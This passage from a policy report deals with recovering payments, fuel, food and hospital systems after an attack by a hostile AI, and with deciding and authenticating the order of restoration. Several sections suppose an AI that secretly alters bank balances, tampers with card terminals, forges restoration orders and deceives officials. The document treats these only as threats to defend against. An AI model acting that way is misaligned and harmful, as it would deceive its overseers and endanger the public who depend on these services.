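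Even in 1970 the arrangement was becoming riskier as the strike continued. *Money and Credit* (2018) argues that without a way to clear and settle cheques, the number of unpaid cheques and the risk of holding them could only grow, so a much longer strike would have done far more damage. Suppose each week a farmer writes a £100 cheque to a grocer, the grocer writes one to a garage, and the garage writes one to the farmer. A bank would cancel all three. Without a bank, the unpaid cheques total £7,800 after 26 weeks, although nobody owes anything overall. If the garage then fails, the other two may have to argue about who bears the loss.

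People could do the cancelling by hand, but not on a modern scale. If each of 10,000 households made ten payments a week and a clerk could process 100 a day, the town would need 200 clerks.

### Safeguards in place by 2026

Some countries have prepared a fallback for each part of a payment. To protect account records, the American financial industry set up Sheltered Harbor in 2015. Every night, participating banks store an encrypted copy of their customers' account data in a standard format, in a vault separate from their own networks. If a bank failed, another firm could load the copy and let customers reach their money. Restoring a nightly copy would lose at most about a day's transactions. There seems to be no public case of a bank using one in a real emergency. If an AI had been altering balances for months, the copies would contain the altered balances too. Banks would need to keep many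 dated copies and compare them with something outside their systems, such as customers' printed statements.

Finland has a backup system that also makes payments. Banks regularly report account and card data to the Financial Stability Authority, and if one bank's systems are down for a long time, its customers can use emergency accounts. They could receive money, make transfers within Finland, pay by debit card and withdraw cash from certain machines, according to the Bank of Finland's *Securing daily payments*. Wages might arrive a few days late, according to the Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Securing daily payments*. The system relies on unaffected banks operating normally, so it may not cope if every bank needs it at once.

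Finance Finland (2026), the industry's association, says that the emergency accounts are independent of the backup arrangements for paying in shops. This is useful because an attacker who disabled one would not automatically disable the other. But both depend on electricity and telecommunications, and Klepp (2026), in *The Show Goes On in Finland*, calls working telecommunications critical to keeping payments going.

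The Nordic countries have been making cards work offline in shops. Sweden's system started on 1 July 2026, after an agreement between its central bank and the payments industry, according to Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026). People can buy essential goods with a physical card and PIN during communications failures of up to seven days. In an offline payment, the chip on the card typically checks the PIN, and the terminal stores the payment until it can send it. Like Dunnes in 1970, the shop can't see whether the customer has any money left, but now the chip proves the card is genuine.

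Somebody therefore has to bear the losses. Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025* (2025) listed abuse of the system and the division of credit risk among the unsettled questions. Iceland limits the risk with a cap, normally 50,000 krónur per card. Its central bank made offline payments possible from the same date for necessities such as groceries, fuel and medicine, according to RegAlert's *Offline Card Payments* (2026). Norway, Denmark and Estonia have announced similar plans, TechRound reported. Sweden's next step may be an offline version of Swish, its most popular mobile payment service. That version is under investigation, according to Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026).

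Governments designed these schemes for a cut cable or a failed bank. After a hostile AI attack, the terminals would also be suspect, though many shops use identical models, and each model would need only one verified copy of the software. Seven days is also short, since the imaginary city's fifty checkers would clear 1,400 machines in that time, fewer than its hospitals own. Cash can last longer, but only one Finn in ten still uses it as a main way to pay, according to TechRound. Suomi.fi's *Disruptions in payment systems*, the Finnish government's advice to households, suggests keeping enough cash for a few days and opening accounts at two banks.

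### When billing and ordering stop food and fuel

A company can stop delivering goods because its office computers have failed, even if its pumps and lorries still work. On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, found ransomware on its business network and shut down the whole pipeline. Its chief executive told Congress that the company did so to keep the malware from reaching the control systems. CNN, citing people briefed on the matter, reported that the billing system was also down and that managers worried they could not charge customers correctly. Both reasons may have played a part.

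The pipeline restarted on 12 May, but by then drivers had rushed to fill their tanks and thousands of filling stations had run dry. Colonial paid about $4.4 million for a decryption tool, which was so slow that the company also relied on its own backups. If billing was part of the problem, staff could have read the meters at each delivery point, recorded the figures by hand and sent the bills later. Electricity companies could do the same if their markets were offline. A government could make this easier by guaranteeing that suppliers would be paid.

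The Co-op, a British grocery chain with more than 2,000 shops, had a similar problem with ordering. When hackers got in at the end of April 2025, it switched off part of its IT to stop them going further. Food was still available, but the systems used to tell depots what to send to each shop were not working properly, and shelves emptied for weeks. The Co-op ranked shops by the harm a shortage would do, sending extra deliveries to remote shops whose customers had nowhere else to buy food. It later put the lost sales at £206 million. Marks & Spencer, attacked at about the same time, used manual processes to move food and threw more of it away.

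To simplify ordering, each of 2,000 shops could phone the depot once a day and say how many standard pallets of basic food it needs, instead of choosing among thousands of products. At two minutes a call, nine people could take all the orders in an eight-hour shift. Customers would have little choice, and shops would waste some food.

### Comparing the two kinds of harm

When hospitals lose their computers, medical harm starts within hours and falls mainly on their own patients. Neighbouring hospitals that are still working can prevent much of it by taking in some of those patients. A region where every hospital is down would therefore do well to restore one hospital in each district before a second in any district.

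The harm from a payment outage starts slowly, because people have some food at home, fuel in the tank and perhaps a little cash. It then reaches people whose own bank still works, since a shop that most customers can't pay will soon be unable to pay its suppliers. Restoring one bank completely would help only that bank's customers, so it makes more sense to give everyone a basic service first, such as letting them spend a small amount each week from their last trusted balance.

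These patterns make it risky to rank hospitals and payments by the harm each outage does on the first day. In an invented example, a hospital core and a payments core each take four days to restore. Without the hospital core, the harm is a constant 10 units a day. Without the payments core, it is 1 unit a day for three days and then doubles every day. The table also shows what happens if offline cards and cash keep payment harm at 1 unit a day for the first seven days.

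| Order | Total harm without a payment fallback | Total harm with a seven-day fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals first | 40 + 65 = 105 | 40 + 9 = 49 |
| Payments first | 80 + 5 = 85 | 80 + 4 = 84 |

Payment systems should be restored before hospitals if there is no fallback for payments, even though losing them does only a tenth as much harm on the first day as losing the hospitals' computers. A fallback such as offline cards lets checkers safely start with the hospitals, which may save patients' lives, as long as someone can check the card terminals quickly or people have enough cash to do without them.

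## Who decides the order, and by what rules

An order of restoration works only if someone can make the computers' owners follow it. Private companies own much of the infrastructure in most rich countries. American officials often say the private share in the United States is about 85 per cent, though the source of that figure is unclear. After an attack by a hostile AI, these companies would all bid for the same clean machines and the same people to check their systems.

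Suppose a bank that can't trade would pay £50,000 for a day of a checker's time, and a small hospital can afford £1,000. In an open market the bank gets the checker even if patients are dying, because its bid reflects its own losses, not the public's. No price could produce a specialist in control systems within a few weeks, which weakens the best argument for the market, that high prices attract more supply. South Korea's government could restore systems by its own grades after the Daejeon fire partly because it owned them. A government ranking private companies would need legal power over them.

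### Four legal schemes

Several governments already have powers that could help, though none of them was designed for a recovery on this scale.

| Scheme | Who decides | Test | Use in a cyber emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | European Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Five criteria, including severity and the risk of spread | Designed for one, but ENISA does not disclose who has used it |
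| US Telecommunications Service Priority | CISA, after an application | How quickly losing a line would do serious harm, and to what | No known public case |
| US Defense Production Act ratings | Federal departments | Whether national defence needs the order | No known public case |
| Australian intervention powers | Home affairs minister | Serious harm that the owner can't or won't prevent | No known public case |

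The European Union's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025) set up the Reserve, which consists of security firms under contract to help after serious incidents. Companies can't apply to it themselves. National authorities apply on their behalf, and EU institutions and some associated countries can apply too. Applicants must already have done what they can to limit the damage. Officials then consider:

- the scale and severity of the incident
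- the type of organisation, with priority for "essential entities", which are mostly large organisations in sectors such as energy and health
- the likely impact on the countries or institutions affected
- the risk that the incident will spread across borders
- what the applicant has done to help itself

They must reply within 48 hours. The same criteria apply to competing requests, and if requests tie, a member state takes priority over an EU institution or an outside country.

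The act gives the criteria no weights, and none of them measures a job's benefit relative to the work it needs. Suppose one request would prevent 20 units of harm a day and needs 400 expert-days, while another would prevent 10 and needs 50. The first addresses the more severe harm, but Smith's rule would put the second ahead because it prevents four times as much daily harm per expert-day.

The Reserve is also small, with €36 million according to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025). If an expert-day cost €1,500, that would buy 24,000 days, enough to check all the computers in little more than two of the imaginary cities. Agence Europe reported that Moldova was the only non-EU country to have benefited, and the EU has since admitted Ukraine to the Reserve, according to Digital Watch's *EU extends Cybersecurity Reserve support to Ukraine*. Because ENISA keeps users' identities confidential,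 outsiders can't tell whether officials have ever had to choose between two requests.

Under FCC rules, the Telecommunications Service Priority program determines which lines American carriers install or repair first, according to CISA's *Service Vendor Guide* (2025). Essential lines receive a level from 1 to 5. Level 1 covers lines needed for national survival in a nuclear attack and the control links carriers need to restore everything else. Military readiness and attack warning come next, then public health and safety, then welfare and the economy. This order partly meets the demand that defence should come first. In most categories, a line qualifies if an interruption of between a few minutes and a day would do serious harm, a test similar to a tolerable outage.

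Giving carriers' control links the top level accounts for dependencies more clearly than anything else in the four schemes. But organisations have to apply for a restoration level before their line fails, so a clinic that never applied has none. A companion scheme for mobile calls ranks people instead of lines. CISA (2023) lists five categories and puts utility staff in the fourth, behind policymakers, disaster and military command, and public health and police. If carriers followed those categories in heavy congestion, a grid engineer's call could wait behind a hospital manager's, even though the hospital needs power from the grid.

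The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets federal departments put a rating on an order. The supplier must normally accept a rated order and fill it before unrated ones. The act's definition of national defence includes restoring critical infrastructure, so it could cover recovery from a hostile AI. In 2020 the government used ratings to get ventilators and masks. Congress has to renew most of the act periodically.

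There are only two ratings, DX and DO, and DX takes precedence. If two orders have the same rating, the supplier fills them by delivery date, regardless of the harm a delay would do, so a waterworks would wait behind a payroll office whose order had an earlier date. The act also excludes contracts of employment, so a department could require a security firm to take a job but could not force an individual analyst to work.

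Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act goes further by letting the home affairs minister authorise officials to order a company to act during a serious cyber incident. As a last resort, and with the agreement of the prime minister and defence minister, the Australian Signals Directorate can enter the company's systems itself. The minister must be satisfied that the owner is unwilling or unable to respond properly, and each authorisation lasts at most 20 days. After thefts of customer data from Optus and Medibank in 2022, the minister at the time called the law useless in practice because it did not cover the aftermath of an incident, and parliament widened it in 2024. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) treats the Act as part of an international shift towards enforceable duties for infrastructure owners.

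These powers could force one company to give up a clean machine, but the act does not specify which company should receive it. All four schemes also assume that restoring a service is beneficial. A carrier that followed its priority levels might reconnect a line that authorities had cut to contain the AI.

### How Anthropic rationed Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic, a private company, had to decide who should get Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws far better than earlier models did. Anthropic judged it too dangerous to release publicly and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

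Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. The company also gave access to the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (units of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

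Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) comes closest to a published test. The company estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. This measure favours makers of widely used software, whose repairs can protect many customers at once. New members also had to meet security requirements.

The table shows how access changed, based on Anthropic's announcements, The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, Quartz (2026) and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

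| Date in 2026 | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | About 50 organisations have Mythos Preview |
| By early May | White House | Blocks access for roughly 70 more companies |
| 2 June | Anthropic, after working with the government | Adds about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and health care |
| 12 June | US government | Bars foreigners from the successor model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables it for everyone |
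| Mid-June | Anthropic | Some members keep Mythos Preview, but ENISA loses its promised access |
| 26 June | US government | Lets about 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | US government | Lifts the restrictions |
| 6 October | Anthropic | Opens three levels of access to applicants |

The White House objected partly because it thought Anthropic lacked computing power. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). If that was right, the company was rationing the model mainly because it was dangerous, and adding one recipient would have taken little from the others. A checker at a hospital, by contrast, can't also be at a waterworks, so the case is better evidence about who decides than about how to divide a fixed supply.

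Critics objected mainly to how much discretion Anthropic had. The Next Web noted that outsiders could not see why Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos kept Mythos Preview while ENISA lost its place. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a closed model can leave defence dependent on "a vendor's private allocation decisions", and prefers access for any defender who passes an identity check.

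CISA was not in the first group given access to Mythos Preview either, although the National Security Agency was using the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Infrastructure operators often look to CISA for help deciding what to protect first. CISA got full access in June, but the White House had not yet set clear rules for using the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

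There is some evidence that the chosen firms benefited. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 of them with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms already excluded. Firms with access disclosed more than twice as many flaws as before and fixed them just as quickly. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change.

Giving the model to the largest software makers may also have helped other companies by freeing outside researchers to work on their software. These researchers had no access to the model. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on the chosen firms' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. But Anthropic did not choose the firms at random, and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. Mosk also could not see whether customers installed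 the repairs.

By October Anthropic had moved from choosing members to accepting applications. Under its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), individuals and organisations can apply for basic defensive access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The top level is for teams that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. The company can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. Applicants can now read the conditions, but a company still decides who meets them.

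### Principles from medicine

Doctors and philosophers have long argued about how to ration organs, vaccines and intensive care. *Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) sorts the proposed rules into four groups: maximise the total benefit, favour the worst off, treat people equally, and promote or reward usefulness to others. It argues that no single rule is enough. The paper is about patients, so applying its principles to infrastructure takes some interpretation.

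Suppose, using invented numbers, that a city's waterworks serves 800,000 people and six small hospitals serve 60,000 between them. The available checkers need ten days for the waterworks and ten for the hospitals, so whichever goes second returns on day 20. Staff can run the waterworks by hand for five days, after which bad water kills four people a day. Without their computers, the hospitals together lose one extra patient a day.

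To *save the most lives*, the checkers should start with the waterworks. Starting there leads to 40 deaths, 20 from water and 20 in the hospitals, while starting with the hospitals leads to 70. The answer would change if staff could run the waterworks by hand for 18 days or more, so planners need to know how long staff can do that.

*Helping the worst off* seems to favour the hospitals, whose patients are already ill. But Persad and colleagues reject treating the sickest first, because it ignores how much good the treatment will do. Their own system gives the highest priority to people aged roughly 15 to 40, so it would not put the waterworks first to protect infants, who are especially vulnerable to contaminated water. Planners might instead define the worst off as people with the fewest alternatives, such as residents of a district whose next hospital is two hours away.

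*Equal chances* means a lottery, but the odds depend on how tickets are allocated. One ticket for the waterworks and one for the hospitals gives each an even chance, while one ticket per resident gives the waterworks a 93 per cent chance. A lottery is more useful for choosing among the six hospitals if their needs are similar, and officials can draw lots in public without a computer. Persad and colleagues reject first-come, first-served because it favours people with money and connections. After an attack, it would also favour owners whose telephones still worked.

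*Rewarding those who help others* can refer to past or future help. Hospitals need water to clean instruments, so a rule based on future help favours restoring the waterworks first. Past help might favour a hospital that had taken in its neighbours' patients. The system Persad and colleagues recommend includes future help as a criterion in public health emergencies but does not reward past help. Such rewards could encourage operators to store clean software before an attack, but they could also disadvantage the patients of an unprepared hospital, who did not choose its managers.

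Restoring only a minimal core of the waterworks at first may do more good than choosing the right principle for the order. If the checkers could clear the pump and treatment controls in two days, then the hospitals in ten, and leave the rest of the waterworks until later, only 12 people would die.

Anthropic's decisions in 2026 resembled three of these principles, although the company did not describe them that way. Its estimate of 100 million people per partner corresponds to maximising benefit. StateScoop reports that it also offered $15 million in credits to state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with up to $100,000 for smaller ones. These credits help defenders with little money. A further $35 million in credits supports open-source developers, whose work protects everyone who uses their software, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen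 Cyber Defense* (2026).

### Countries that share a grid or a supplier

A government that ranked functions only by harm to its own citizens could delay a neighbour's recovery, and might harm itself too. Suppose two countries share a grid, and the only engineers who can check its protective relays work for a company in one of them. If that country keeps the engineers at home, the neighbour's half of the grid stays without power and can't send any back. Planners could avoid this by drawing one dependency graph for both countries and counting harm in both, but they would need an agreement beforehand on who could send the engineers abroad.

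The EU's rules cover only its Cybersecurity Reserve. The Cyber Solidarity Act leaves national security to each member state, so EU officials could not order one country to lend its own checkers to another. American priority ratings could put domestic orders ahead of foreign ones, though the United States has arrangements with some allies for defence supplies.

The dispute over Mythos shows how quickly a supplier's government can change the terms of access. Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. Chatham House argues that restricting allies' access weakens the cooperation needed in a shared crisis. The French MEP Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, quoted in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, had already said that Europe could not claim strategic autonomy if Washington decided which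 models it could see.

A rule based on nationality can also shrink the workforce at home. The June directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. If a similar rule excluded ten of the imaginary city's fifty checkers, checking all 40,000 machines would take 250 days instead of 200.

### Speed and accountability

Quick decisions with no stated reasons are hard to correct. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The company had a commercial interest in keeping its product available, but the government reversed itself in less than three weeks, which suggests it had not settled its policy before acting.

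Careful decisions also do harm if they take too long. In the ranking example with five functions, the best order led to 183 units of harm, and the combined harm rate was 31 units a day. A two-day hearing before work began would add 62 units, or 34 per cent. Planners' errors added less, 28 per cent, when all four of their harm rates were wrong by a factor of two in the worst combination. In an emergency it may therefore be better to start with an imperfect order than to spend two days improving it.

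Governments could have most of the debate before any attack by publishing the criteria and letting operators challenge their ranking. During the recovery, an official would apply the list and give each departure from it a written reason and an expiry date. A court or parliamentary committee could review the reasons later. The Cyber Solidarity Act does part of this by requiring countries that use the Reserve to report within two months on what it achieved. But the act protects the Commission, ENISA and the users from contractual liability for damage the services cause to third parties. That may help them act quickly, though it leaves an injured company with fewer ways to seek compensation.

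### Authenticating the orders

A hostile AI could also try to change the order of restoration, for example by sending a false instruction to restore a data centre before a hospital. The printed codes that protect orders to grid crews would also work here, but the people checking them would need to know who has authority to change the list and who takes over if that person is unreachable.

Requiring approval from several officials makes an order harder to forge but easier to block. Suppose the AI has a 5 per cent chance of deceiving or impersonating any one official, and each official is unreachable 10 per cent of the time.

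| Approval needed | Chance that a false order succeeds | Chance that a genuine order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 5% | 10% |
| Both of two officials | 0.25% | 19% |
| Any two of three officials | 0.7% | 2.8% |

Requiring approval from any two of three officials is better on both counts than relying on one. These figures assume that whether one official is deceived doesn't affect the chance that another is. If all three saw the same false report about a failing dam, they might all approve the same mistake, so at least one should get information by another route, such as a telephone call to staff at the site.

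Checkers could also keep a signed paper copy of the original list and follow it unless a valid order changed it. Work would then continue in a reasonable order if communications failed, and an AI that blocked every message would gain little. The list could limit later orders by requiring someone to bring the authorisation to restart a large data centre in person. Carriers could also keep paper copies of their priority levels, because an AI that altered the electronic records could move a line up the queue without sending anyone an order.
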